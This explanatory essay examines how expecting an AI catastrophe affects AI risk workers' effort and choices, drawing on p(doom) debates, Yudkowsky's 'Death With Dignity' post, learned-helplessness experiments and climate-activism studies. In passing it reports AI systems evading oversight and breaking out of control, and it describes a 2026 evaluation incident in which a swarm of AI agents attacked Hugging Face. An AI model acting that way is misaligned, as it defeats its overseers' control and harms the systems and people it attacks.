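# Hopelessness and the strategic choices of AI risk workers

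## Pessimism, hopelessness and the choices they affect

AI risk workers are people who work to prevent an AI catastrophe, including researchers, policy analysts, funders and campaigners. An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many AI risk workers, but by no means all, expect one to happen despite their efforts. Since 2022, AI risk workers have publicly debated whether someone who expects a catastrophe should carry on, stop, take bigger risks, or drop rules they would keep if things looked better.

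The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 are in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. These figures are rough because the compiler guessed them from each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profiles and output. One commenter noticed that the latest revision had also raised the counts for earlier years, and inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

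Nate Soares, president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), holds a fairly typical pessimistic view. He thinks a sufficiently capable AI could develop objectives that conflict with human interests, evade oversight, improve itself and set up the infrastructure it needs to run without people. Companies are competing to build such systems, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI. He puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 50%, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, puts it at around 10%.

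People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom). No scientific method produces these numbers, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out, so a p(doom) is best read as a summary of one person's judgement. "Doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or loss of control to others, so two people who both say 50% may have different events in mind. The time windows also differ, from ten years for Soares to a century for some others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, that the probability is effectively zero.

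### Four things that people run together

From here on, pessimism means the belief that a good outcome is unlikely. Effort may still help, depending on its marginal effect, which is how much one more unit of effort changes the probability of a good outcome. Helplessness is the belief that one's own actions make no difference to the outcome, and a person can hold it while expecting everything to turn out well. Despair is a feeling that can come and go within a day while the person's estimates stay the same.

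Hopelessness is broader than any of these. A hopeless person expects the bad outcome, expects no action to change it, and stops looking for one that might. Giving up the search does the most damage, because someone who isn't looking is unlikely to find the option that would prove them wrong.

A surgeon whose patient has a 5% chance of survival with an operation and none without it is right to be pessimistic. Yet she raises the patient's chance by 5 percentage points, which may be far more than she adds for a healthier patient whom any competent colleague could have treated. She may feel wretched about the case, but she is not hopeless as long as she is still searching for the source of the bleeding.

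A football supporter whose team is four goals down with five minutes left faces similar odds to the surgeon. He can go home early without hurting his team's chances, because his presence doesn't affect the result, whatever the score. If the surgeon goes home early, the patient dies. The probability of success is about the same in both cases but the right choice is the opposite, so the probability alone can't determine whether to stop.

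A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and still work well. She thinks the remaining 10% depends partly, if only slightly, on work like hers, so she drops experiments that fail and looks for better ones. Her position is consistent, and she doesn't need to convince herself that the risk is lower to keep going. Evidence that her work changes nothing would undermine her reasons for doing it, but whether her work has an effect is a separate question from whether the world is in trouble.

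In real cases too, people's estimates of the risk are only loosely tied to how they act. In November 2026 Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* relayed a Business Insider report on how six AI safety experts manage their money. Yampolskiy, who puts extinction at 99.9% over the next century unless humanity changes course, still saves for retirement, because even a small chance of survival makes the money worth having. Zvi Mowshowitz, founder of a policy nonprofit, puts catastrophe at roughly 70% in his lifetime and also saves, partly for his family's peace of mind. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is at 15% and saves more than he used to, since AI might take away jobs. Soares has put nothing into his pension account for about a decade, but he hasn't given up on the cause. He says he does everything he can to prevent extinction and adds, "I don't think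 it's inevitable." Six people picked by a reporter can't establish a pattern, but they do show that a high p(doom) doesn't dictate one way of living.

### Why the same improvement looks smaller from below

A low probability of success is different from a low marginal effect, but the two are mathematically related. If the chance of success is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds always adds the same amount to the log odds (one bit, if the logarithm is to base 2), but the resulting increase in probability depends heavily on the starting point.

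| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after doubling | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |

So the improvement that takes an even chance to 67% takes a 1% chance only to about 2%. Two researchers can agree entirely on how good a new result is, and one will see a breakthrough where the other sees a rounding error. (The same flattening happens at the top. Someone who starts at 99% gains half a point from a doubling, so the very confident have as little to get excited about as the very gloomy.)

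Pessimists are right to feel that doubling the odds of survival achieves less when survival is unlikely. Starting from 1%, a doubling adds about a seventeenth as much probability as it does from 50%. Their mistake is to treat this small gain as worthless. With some eight billion people alive, one percentage point of survival comes to about eighty million lives in expectation. Doublings also build on each other. Seven in a row take 1% past 50%, although the first three only get it to 7.5%.

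Log odds are a way to measure progress, but they provide no evidence that anyone is making any. If survival requires solving five separate problems, a good answer to one of them may barely change the odds. Whether a given piece of work doubles the odds, raises them slightly or does nothing depends on the work itself.

### The "Death With Dignity" post

On April Fool's Day 2022, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field debates its ideas. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend, and that people should instead work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. He defined dignity in units of humanity's log odds of survival, which is how log odds entered this debate. Anyone who follows this definition keeps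 trying to prevent the catastrophe but stops expecting to succeed.

In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a MIRI colleague said that the post's title was a joke, as was the final answer, in which Yudkowsky half-pretends that the whole post is a prank. The pessimism was sincere, but MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share the outlook. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers had put the risk at between 66% and 98%. Some readers found it hard to tell which parts of the post were serious, understandably, since the post itself joked about that.

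People keep returning to the post in later debates because one of the best-known people in the field treated failure as nearly certain and then discussed how to act, arguing in passing against wishful planning, lying and unethical schemes to save the world. The first reactions were divided along the same lines as later arguments. In one prominent reply, a reader set aside the odds and rejected the attitude, calling it "tantamount to giving up" on an emotional level. Another reader said the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment.

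### The mood in 2026

Four years later, *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, asked more specifically whether the AI safety community had passed a point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside its control. This definition of losing combines pessimism with helplessness. A commenter objected to the helplessness part because other actors might still be able to steer the outcome. The objection is sound, since a community can lose its influence while the world's prospects improve.

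The series begins with the plan its author says the community followed in 2024, which was to buy time through voluntary commitments by AI companies, use AI systems to do safety research, and turn the results into technical and political solutions. The reasons for doom in the second part of *Have we already lost?* mostly describe how that plan failed. Companies wrote weak commitments or loosened strong ones, and Anthropic, which had pioneered such commitments, was among those that loosened theirs. AI progress was so fast that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Ambitious research programmes, such as reverse-engineering neural networks, had not produced major results. Most of the field's talent had gone to Anthropic (a commenter called this an exaggeration), and the US administration opposed AI safety outright.

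*Have we already lost?* nevertheless answers no, and its third part gives the reasons. Almost nobody with power wants to be killed by an AI. American voters distrust the technology, though mainly because of electricity and jobs. Most government institutes and company safety teams still exist, and Anthropic's models compete with the best. Makeshift methods of training and monitoring have kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Much of the bad news counts against one particular plan, and people who abandon that plan can still pursue the goal.

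In April the author had written that models were poor at covert action without heavy prompting, which was one reason for optimism. That reason looked weaker in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents coordinated a successful attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent six days studying the attack and published 91 pages about it. The newsletter Platformer reported that alarmed messages were circulating within hours.

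*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum post by someone who works at a safety organisation, describes how the incident affected its writer. The writer had put p(doom) at 5 to 15%, largely by feel, and now suspects that the estimate stayed there partly because they wanted a position they could tolerate emotionally. They now see serious loss of control as "the default path" unless society responds. But they also think humanity will more likely than not leave that path, and they feel surer than before that their work is worthwhile. The writer is very frightened but, by the definitions above, neither a pessimist nor helpless.

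Fear of AI reached a much larger audience in September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In a thread reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Security experts interviewed for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) were less alarmed and thought the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Coxon's warning spread so widely because the events of 2026 had made people more receptive to concerns about AI risk that others had been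 raising for years.

Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, calls this kind of pessimism an "existential mood", a public mood that rests on assumed answers to questions about extinction. Torres lists how probable extinction is and whether it is inevitable as separate questions, but people in such a mood can easily confuse them.

By late October the people closest to the subject sounded more urgent than resigned. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reported on a picnic that a community organiser had deliberately placed between the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. One guest had turned down an Amazon job at nearly $200,000 a year for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay. Another was questioning her plans for a PhD. Elliot Callender, a protest organiser who expects a superhuman AI to break out and expects one escape to be final, had decided to spend the rest of his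 life trying to prevent that. He also said he now steps into crossings while cars are still coming, because ten seconds saved are worth more to him when he has less time left. The picnic is a poor place to look for people who have given up, since they were unlikely to attend.

### The responses in dispute

The most obvious response to expected failure is to stop. This is a form of disengagement, which means withdrawing effort from a goal, whether or not one leaves the job. A person can also stay in the field and drift towards easier or more pleasant work. Someone who sees no way to succeed on realistic assumptions may plan around an unlikely assumption instead. A related idea in card games is the "out", an event that could still let a losing player win. Part of the dispute is over when playing for an out is sensible and when it is make-believe.

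People who think there is little left to lose may act more boldly. They may gamble on a high-variance strategy, one with a wide range of possible results, for its small chance of a very good one. A person or group may also act unilaterally, doing something that affects everyone without the others' agreement. People who despair of cooperation may join the race to build advanced AI because they think somebody worse will otherwise win it. Some may conclude that the stakes excuse them from norms such as honesty, non-violence or obedience to law, which people keep even when breaking them looks useful. In his post, Yudkowsky argues instead for acting carefully, continuing to look for options and keeping one's rules, even when one expects to fail.

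## What experiments show about helplessness, effort and problem solving

Yudkowsky advises people who expect to fail to keep looking for options, and psychology offers some evidence on whether they can. Since the 1960s psychologists have studied what animals and people do after their actions have repeatedly made no difference. Many stop trying, or stop learning from what they try, even in a new situation they could control. Psychologists call this learned helplessness. Their subjects were mostly dogs, rats and students, which limits how far the results apply to AI risk workers.

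### Lack of control without extra pain

In early experiments at the University of Pennsylvania, dogs that had received shocks they couldn't escape later sat through shocks they could have ended by jumping over a barrier. The pain may have worn them out, or they may have learned that nothing they did would help. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated these explanations by giving two groups of dogs the same amount of shock and giving only one group a way to stop it.

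Researchers strapped 16 dogs into hammocks, with a panel on either side of each dog's head, and gave each dog 64 shocks about 90 seconds apart. Eight of the dogs could end each shock by pressing a panel. For the other eight, the panels did nothing, and each shock lasted as long as the first group's average for that trial. A third group of eight received no shocks at this stage. The next day, all 24 dogs had ten trials in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. In each trial, the lights dimmed and a shock came through the floor ten seconds later. A dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier.

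| Experience in the hammock | Average failures to escape in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times | Average time to jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 | 27.0 seconds |
| Same shocks, no control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 | 48.2 seconds |
| No shocks | 2.25 | 1 of 8 | 25.9 seconds |

If pain alone had caused the passivity, both groups that received shocks in the hammock should have done badly. The dogs with control did about as well as the dogs that had received none. (The experimenters did drop two dogs that never learned to use the panel, which might have flattered the group with control. They later tested one of the two in the box, and it escaped normally. The other was too ill.)

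The helpless dogs also failed to learn from success. Occasionally one jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then sat through the next one. An ordinary dog that jumps successfully once will probably do it again. This is the more worrying half of the finding for anyone whose job is to search for a solution, because a helpless searcher may stumble on something that works and fail to use it.

In another experiment, Seligman and Maier let nine dogs learn to escape in the box before exposing them to shocks they couldn't control. These dogs did not become passive afterwards, and they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without that earlier experience. Dogs that had only received inescapable shocks in the box were not protected, so the benefit came from having had control, not from knowing the box. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) got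 dogs that were already helpless to escape again by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock.

### Noise, puzzles and anagrams

*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man* (Hiroto and Seligman, 1975) reports an experiment with 96 students, divided into twelve groups of eight. Half the students heard 45 bursts of an unpleasant tone. Some could stop it by pressing a button four times, some had a button that did nothing, and some only listened. The other half looked at cards that differed in features such as letter, colour and size. Some had to work out which feature the experimenter had picked. Others had the same task, but the experimenter called their choices right or wrong on a fixed schedule, so no answer was correct. The rest just looked at the cards.

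Everyone then got a solvable task, either sliding a knob to stop a tone or solving twenty anagrams that were all scrambled in the same order. The experimenters paired each kind of earlier experience with each kind of test so they could see whether failing to stop a noise would carry over to a word puzzle.

| Uncontrollable experience | Later task | Performance against the other groups |
|---|---|---|
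| Tone | Stopping a tone | Worse |
| Tone | Anagrams | Fewer solved, and more slowly, but no significant difference in spotting the pattern |
| Unsolvable problems | Stopping a tone | Worse |
| Unsolvable problems | Anagrams | No significant difference after three problems, worse after four |

Hiroto and Seligman claim in their abstract to have found helplessness in all four experiments, but they originally found it in only three. They found it in the fourth after repeating the experiment with new students and an extra unsolvable problem. That change of procedure and the small groups of eight make the evidence weaker than it appears in the abstract. The experiments do show that helplessness can carry over from one task to a very different one. However, the students knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, and nobody tested whether any helplessness lasted after they left.

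Students who only listened to the tone had no trouble afterwards. They heard the same noise as the helpless group but hadn't tried and failed to stop it. So exposure to something bad and unstoppable was not enough to cause helplessness, at least when it was a mildly annoying tone.

Believing that effort is useless can apparently affect people much as trying and failing does. In an earlier experiment, Hiroto (1974) told some participants that the outcome depended on chance and others that it depended on skill. The chance instructions made people worse at escaping the noise, much as uncontrollable noise did. Of the early experiments, this one is closest to the situation of someone who reads a persuasive argument that nothing will work.

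It is less clear what goes wrong inside a helpless person. In the 1975 experiments, students who had faced uncontrollable tones or unsolvable problems said they tried as hard as everyone else. They also weren't convinced that the problems had no solution, rating their agreement with that idea between 4 and 5 on average on a seven-point scale. Other psychologists have argued that such people are actively testing wrong hypotheses. Someone who gets random feedback on an easy puzzle might reasonably decide that the rule is complicated, and then overlook a simple rule in the next puzzle. If that account is right, repeated failure may leave a researcher working as hard as before but in a worse direction, and counting her hours would not reveal the problem.

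### How people explain their failures

The original theory of learned helplessness couldn't explain why some people give up on everything after one failure while others give up only on the thing they failed at. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory to focus on how people explain their failures to themselves.

They kept the earlier definition of control. An outcome is uncontrollable for a person if its probability is the same whether or not she performs a given act, and this holds for every voluntary act open to her:

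P(outcome | act) = P(outcome | no act)

When a person has no control over an outcome, everything she could do has a marginal effect of zero, in the terms used above for AI risk workers. According to the 1978 theory, she notices that her actions haven't made a difference, decides why, and uses that explanation to judge what to expect next time. Expecting to lack control again is what reduces her effort. If she never expects this, she should not become helpless, however little control she has.

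Causes can be internal or external, stable or temporary, and global (affecting many areas of life) or specific. A researcher whose method for making a model behave safely has just failed on a larger model could explain the failure with any of the eight combinations.

| Type of cause | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and global | "I'm no good at research" | "Nobody can control systems like these" |
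| Stable and specific | "I can't do this kind of mathematics" | "This method doesn't scale" |
| Temporary and global | "I'm exhausted" | "Nobody can get anything done this year" |
| Temporary and specific | "I rushed that experiment" | "The cluster kept crashing that week" |

A global explanation should make a researcher give up on other projects too, and a stable one should make the effect last. If she says that the method doesn't scale, she should lose interest in the method but not in research. The theory also predicts that the effects grow stronger as she becomes more certain that she has no control.

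A cause is "internal" here if the person thinks that others like her could have succeeded. Abramson and colleagues contrast a father who believes that nobody can cure his child's leukaemia with a student who believes that he is too stupid for an exam his classmates can pass. Both stop trying, but only the student thinks less of himself. A researcher who thinks that alignment is beyond her still has a reason to fund or assist somebody better, unless she thinks it is beyond everyone.

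In the same article, Abramson and colleagues concluded that expecting to have no control makes people passive, whereas expecting a bad outcome makes them sad. Someone with a trust fund that pays $1,000 a month, for example, has no control over the money but isn't sad about it. This is close to the distinction between helplessness and pessimism. If Abramson and colleagues are right, a researcher who expects a catastrophe but thinks that her work matters should be miserable but keep working hard. She should be more cheerful, but do little, if she is sure that other people will solve the problem without her.

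The three researchers who proposed the theory admitted that they had mostly fitted these explanations to finished experiments, which hadn't measured how participants explained their failures. Studies that did measure this had mixed results. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman, 1976) found that depressed students did far better on anagrams when they blamed the difficulty of the earlier problems instead of their own incompetence. But students who weren't depressed did badly after unsolvable problems whichever they blamed. The result for students who weren't depressed fits the theory's prediction that blaming the task won't restore effort, but that prediction makes the depressed students' improvement harder to explain.

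Much of the later research concerned depression. Sweeney, Anderson and Bailey pooled 104 studies in a 1986 meta-analysis and found that people who explained bad events by internal, stable and global causes tended to be more depressed. The correlation doesn't show which came first, since depression may also lead people to explain events this way.

In 1989 Abramson, Metalsky and Alloy revised the theory again, calling the new version the hopelessness theory of depression. They proposed that hopelessness, meaning the expectation of a bad outcome that one can't change, is sufficient to cause one type of depression. They gave less weight to what a person thinks caused a bad event, and added her inferences about what the event will lead to and what it implies about her. Someone can therefore become hopeless after a setback she considers a fluke, if she thinks it will have an irreversible consequence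 such as an AI catastrophe.

Liu, Kleiman and colleagues (2015), in *The Hopelessness Theory of Depression*, reviewed 25 years of research and found consistent support for several of the theory's major components. But the theory is about who becomes depressed, and a depressed researcher may still do good work, so her mood is a poor measure of what she tries.

### When failure makes people try harder

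Several experiments with people produced the opposite of helplessness. In one that Abramson and colleagues describe, students signed up for what looked like two unrelated studies in the same building and failed at a task in the first. In the second, they did better on the next set of problems if the experimenter had called the failed task merely an experiment in learning, but worse if he had told them it was a good predictor of college grades.

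Tennen and Eller found a similar split in 1977 by giving people unsolvable problems and changing only the difficulty labels. People who thought they were failing at easier and easier problems did worse on anagrams afterwards. Those who thought the problems were getting harder did better on the anagrams than they otherwise would have. Failing at something is less damaging when everyone expects it to be hard, and AI alignment has a reputation for being hard.

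Two other studies from the period found no impairment even among people who were exposed to the standard uncontrollable events and given no explanation for them. Abramson and colleagues suspected that the final test was too insensitive to detect impairment. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders call the test insensitive whenever helplessness fails to appear. At the least, the effect in humans depends heavily on the details of the procedure.

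Wortman and Brehm suggested in 1975 that people who expect to have control respond to losing it by trying harder at first, and give up only if the failures continue. The 1978 article suggests that people who leave a situation where they felt helpless may compensate by trying to regain control somewhere else, and that this extra effort fades with time. When it was published, nobody had produced the effect reliably enough to choose between these ideas. Either would explain why one frightening event can leave a person more determined. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes a possible example, in which the writer felt surer after the July attack that the work was worthwhile. A single case can't confirm either idea, and the writer may have changed their mind because of the evidence.

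### Passivity as the starting point

In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman argue that the theory they drew from their dog experiments fifty years earlier was backwards. They had thought that animals learn to be passive. They now argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged pain or threat, and that an animal can learn that it has control.

The evidence comes mainly from rats. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, describe experiments in which one rat can stop a series of shocks to its tail by turning a wheel, while a second rat receives the same shocks but its wheel does nothing. Shocks activate cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. These cells release serotonin in other parts of the brain, which increases fear and suppresses escape. In the rat with a working wheel, part of the prefrontal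 cortex detects that turning the wheel stops the shocks and reduces the brainstem response.

To check this, researchers switched off the relevant part of the cortex in rats with control. The rats still turned the wheel just as well but later behaved as if they'd had no control. When researchers activated the same part in rats whose wheels did nothing, those rats later escaped normally. Rats that had experienced control in adolescence also resisted the effects of uncontrollable shock 56 days later.

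Under the old theory, a discouraged person would need to unlearn the false lesson that nothing works, whereas under the new one she would need to discover that something does. The new theory also raises the possibility that prolonged stress could reduce an AI risk worker's initiative even if she never concludes that her work is useless. The students who listened to the tone without harm are only weak evidence against this, because a few minutes of a tone in a laboratory is not prolonged stress.

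There are good reasons not to apply the rat findings directly to people. The passivity lasted only two or three days. Control didn't protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel out of habit, which uses a different brain circuit. Baratta and colleagues don't know whether anything similar happens in humans. Even in males, control didn't remove every effect of stress, and stress hormones rose as much with control as without it. However, *Learned helplessness and learned controllability* (Tafet and Ortiz Alonso, 2025) links a sense of control to more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus, which broadly matches the rat circuit.

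### Letting go of goals, and expecting the worst

Giving up is sometimes the sensible response, although learned helplessness research makes it look like a malfunction. Carsten Wrosch and colleagues have studied goal disengagement, by which they mean withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal one can no longer reach. In 2003 they reported that people who found it easier to disengage tended to report better wellbeing, as did people who readily found new goals. Their participants included parents of children with cancer, who had had to set aside many ordinary plans. In a later study, Miller and Wrosch followed adolescent girls for a year and found that a marker of inflammation in the blood rose among those who had trouble giving up unreachable goals.

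These are correlations, and people who are already doing well may find it easier to let go. Even if disengagement causes the benefits, they go to the person who disengages. A surgeon who stops worrying about a patient may sleep better, but a study of surgeons' sleep wouldn't measure what happened to the patient. The research also assumes that the goal is out of reach, and AI risk workers disagree about whether theirs is. So it can't show that anyone should resign or ease off, though it does undermine the idea that people who quit always regret it.

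Research on letting go of goals applies more neatly to particular plans than to the goal of preventing a catastrophe. Someone who had counted on voluntary commitments by AI companies can let go of that strategy, stop grieving over it, and put the time into something else that might prevent a catastrophe. Sticking with the old strategy out of loyalty to the cause wouldn't help them or the cause. Psychologists would call this change disengaging from one goal and engaging with another, and in their data both are associated with feeling better.

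In the 1980s, Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimism, a strategy in which a person sets low expectations before an exam or performance, imagines what could go wrong, and uses the anxiety to prepare. In their studies, defensive pessimists performed about as well as optimists, but did worse when the experimenters encouraged them by saying that their past grades gave them every reason to expect success. Norem and Illingworth later found that defensive pessimists also did worse at mental arithmetic when distracted from thinking about how it might go, while optimists did better when distracted.

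Low expectations and high effort can therefore go together, and cheering someone up can backfire. But Norem and Cantor's students were pessimistic about things they usually did well, and they could see that preparation helped. An AI risk worker who puts the chance of survival at 10% is normally reporting what she thinks is true, and she has no past successes at preventing extinction to compare it with. Defensive pessimism more closely resembles how she might approach a particular task. Her pessimism is useful if it leads her to list every way an experiment could mislead her before she runs it.

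### From repeated failure to a single forecast

A student who pressed a button that didn't work found out within seconds that nothing had happened. An AI risk worker gets no such feedback on human survival, because the catastrophe, if it comes, will come only once, and until then she has only a forecast. But she controls much of her working day, and she can see whether her code runs and whether a colleague finds a hole in her argument.

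A forecast can't teach helplessness as the shocks did, because it gives people no series of attempts to learn from. It might instead persuade them in advance that skill is irrelevant, as Hiroto's chance instructions did. But his instructions concerned the task participants were about to do, whereas a forecast that humanity probably won't survive isn't about whether a researcher's experiment will work. To become discouraged about both, she needs some belief that connects them. Believing that nobody can understand these systems would connect them, but believing that governments will act too late might not, at least if she works on something other than policy.

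The laboratory experiments apply better to people who fail repeatedly in their work, such as a campaigner who loses one vote after another or a researcher whose methods stop working with every new generation of models. Even for the campaigner, studies of real activists are a better guide than experiments with buttons and tones.

The experimenters knew that the anagrams had solutions, so they knew that a student who gave up was making a mistake. Nobody has comparable knowledge about AI risk. If no available action reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe, a researcher who gives up is not mistaken about her own influence. Helplessness experiments can't show whether she is right, but they are relevant to how well she would notice if she were wrong.

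Given those limits, the best-supported prediction is that a high p(doom) should not reduce effort by itself. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of survival at 10% with her work and 9.99% without it. She has some control by the psychologists' definition, because her work changes the chance of survival. But she could never detect a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point from experience. A dog in the box could feel the shock stop, while she has to rely on an argument that her work helps. That may make her belief easier to lose, though nobody in these experiments had to sustain effort with so little evidence that it helped.

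Someone who believes that nothing she does matters should start fewer projects and respond less when one succeeds. This prediction also applies reasonably well to AI risk workers, and it should be strongest for those who are certain and who attribute their failures to global, lasting causes. Reactions to good news are a poor test of it, because even a real improvement adds little to a very low chance of survival. A researcher who reacts weakly to a promising result may be helpless, or may just recognize how little the result changes the odds.

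A more direct test would be to ask AI risk workers for their p(doom) and, separately, how much they think their own work changes it, then count the new approaches they try over several months. If the theory is right, their beliefs about their own work should predict that count better than their p(doom) does.

These experiments don't support predictions about how long the effect lasts, including the claim that years of bad news will make a whole field passive. The experimenters tested students within minutes of their failures, and the rats recovered in days. Helpless dogs that went back into the same box a week later mostly failed again, but a week is much shorter than a career.

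The experiments on recovery may be the most useful. Abramson and colleagues report that Klein and Seligman restored people's performance after inescapable noise by giving them four or twelve solvable problems. Teasdale found that remembering past successes and succeeding again changed how people explained a failure equally, but only succeeding again improved their performance. So a manager with a demoralised researcher might do better to offer her a problem with quick, clear results than to argue with her about p(doom). But this should work just as well if the problem has nothing to do with preventing a catastrophe, so she could recover her energy and enjoy the work without affecting the risk.

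## How campaigners behave when they expect to lose

Interviewers at a climate march asked dozens of marchers what gave them hope that people could reduce global warming. One common answer was that nothing did, and that they had come anyway out of a sense of duty. Others said they'd had no hope until they arrived and saw how many people felt the same way. A third group was hopeful and could name particular laws and projects. So some people do campaign for causes they expect to lose, but these interviews can't show how many, because people who had lost hope and stayed home weren't interviewed.

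Larger studies of climate change and political protest give a better idea of what usually happens to people's effort and respect for rules when they think their side is losing. Most participants were students or members of the public, so the results may not fully apply to AI risk workers.

### Gloomy messages and costly effort

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 ways of motivating people to act on climate change. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of these or to a control group, which read a literary passage. One method was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, designed to make people feel bad.

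Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes. They also said whether they would share on social media how much eating less meat and dairy would cut emissions. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching pages for numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed, up to eight, and about half the participants completed all eight.

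Of the 11 messages, the gloomy one did the most to make people willing to share the fact, which would have taken them a few seconds. Their willingness was 12.1% higher than in the control group, with a 94% chance that the true figure lies between 9.8% and 14.6%. But the same message reduced the number of trees people planted, which required boring work.

This looks like helplessness, which Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest as one possible explanation. A vivid account of the damage might make planting a few trees seem futile. However, the methods that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people limit the time they spend on an online survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the negative effects remained, but five of the other methods now appeared to increase planting.

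Another reason to doubt the helplessness explanation is that inviting people to work together also reduced planting, as did asking them to write to a child about what they were doing for the climate. Neither is especially gloomy, so gloom can't be the whole explanation. People also don't seem to have felt that they had done enough by sharing, since those who were willing to share planted more trees in every group.

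In a linked experiment, behavioural scientists and members of the public tried to predict how each method would affect American participants. The scientists were better than the public at predicting changes in belief and policy support, but neither group predicted the effect on tree planting better than simple rules such as assuming no effect. Confident predictions that bad news about AI will spur people to act, or stop them from acting, therefore probably deserve less confidence.

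The gloomy message also described how bad climate change would be rather than saying that nobody could stop it, so it tested fear more than hopelessness. In *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, Feldman and Hart (2015) came closer to testing hopelessness with an online experiment. They compared a message that only described climate damage with messages that also emphasised efficacy, the belief that action can succeed. These messages covered three versions of the belief: that people are capable of taking part in politics, that politicians respond to them, and that political action would help with climate change.

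A person can hold some of these beliefs without the others. An AI policy analyst may know how to brief a minister and expect the minister to listen, yet think that the resulting law won't slow down a laboratory abroad. Telling her that her briefings are excellent won't help, because she already believes that. Experiments with optimistic climate messages have had mixed results, perhaps partly because the messages often address doubts their audiences don't have.

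*Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a more recent paper, reports another large comparison of methods. In it, telling people the size of their own carbon footprint didn't change their behaviour, though environmental agencies have promoted this kind of feedback for years. People may need some reason to think that changing their behaviour would matter, but the failure of one method can't establish that.

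### Doubting that people will act and doubting that they can

Two American surveys from 2013 come closer to separating pessimism from helplessness. In the first, researchers asked 674 adults who accepted that global warming was happening what made them hopeful or doubtful that it could be reduced. About a third didn't answer the question about hope. Among those who did, the most common answer, given by 17%, was that they weren't hopeful. Of those who answered the question about doubt, a quarter said that people didn't care enough or wouldn't change, 18% mentioned greed or money, and only 6% said it was too late.

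For the second survey, the researchers turned these answers into statements and asked 1,310 adults how much they agreed with each. They also asked how likely respondents were to take political action, such as writing to an official or signing a petition, and whether they supported various climate policies. The numbers in the table are standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.17 means that people one standard deviation higher on a belief were 0.17 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other three beliefs held constant.

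| Belief | Intention to take political action | Support for climate policies |
|---|---|---|
| People will solve the problem | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Nature, technology or a higher power will solve it | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| People won't do enough | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Nothing people do can solve it | −0.29 | −0.25 |

People who doubted that others would do enough were slightly more willing to act, but people who thought nothing could be done were clearly less willing. The first belief is a kind of pessimism and the second is close to helplessness, so the results fit the laboratory prediction that expecting a bad outcome shouldn't by itself reduce effort. People in the second row, who expect nature to fix the climate, have as little reason to write to an official as people who think the climate is beyond fixing.

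The link between hoping that people would solve the problem and being willing to take political action was also stronger among those who doubted that people were doing enough. This makes sense if people act only when they think success is possible but won't happen by itself.

The bottom row is less convincing than it looks, because the researchers' measure of fatalism combined different beliefs. One statement was that it was already too late to do anything, and another was that humans can't affect global warming because "you can't fight Mother Nature". Someone who thinks the warming is natural could agree with the second without feeling any despair, and would have no reason to support limits on carbon dioxide. Some of the apparent effect of fatalism may therefore come from disagreement about the science.

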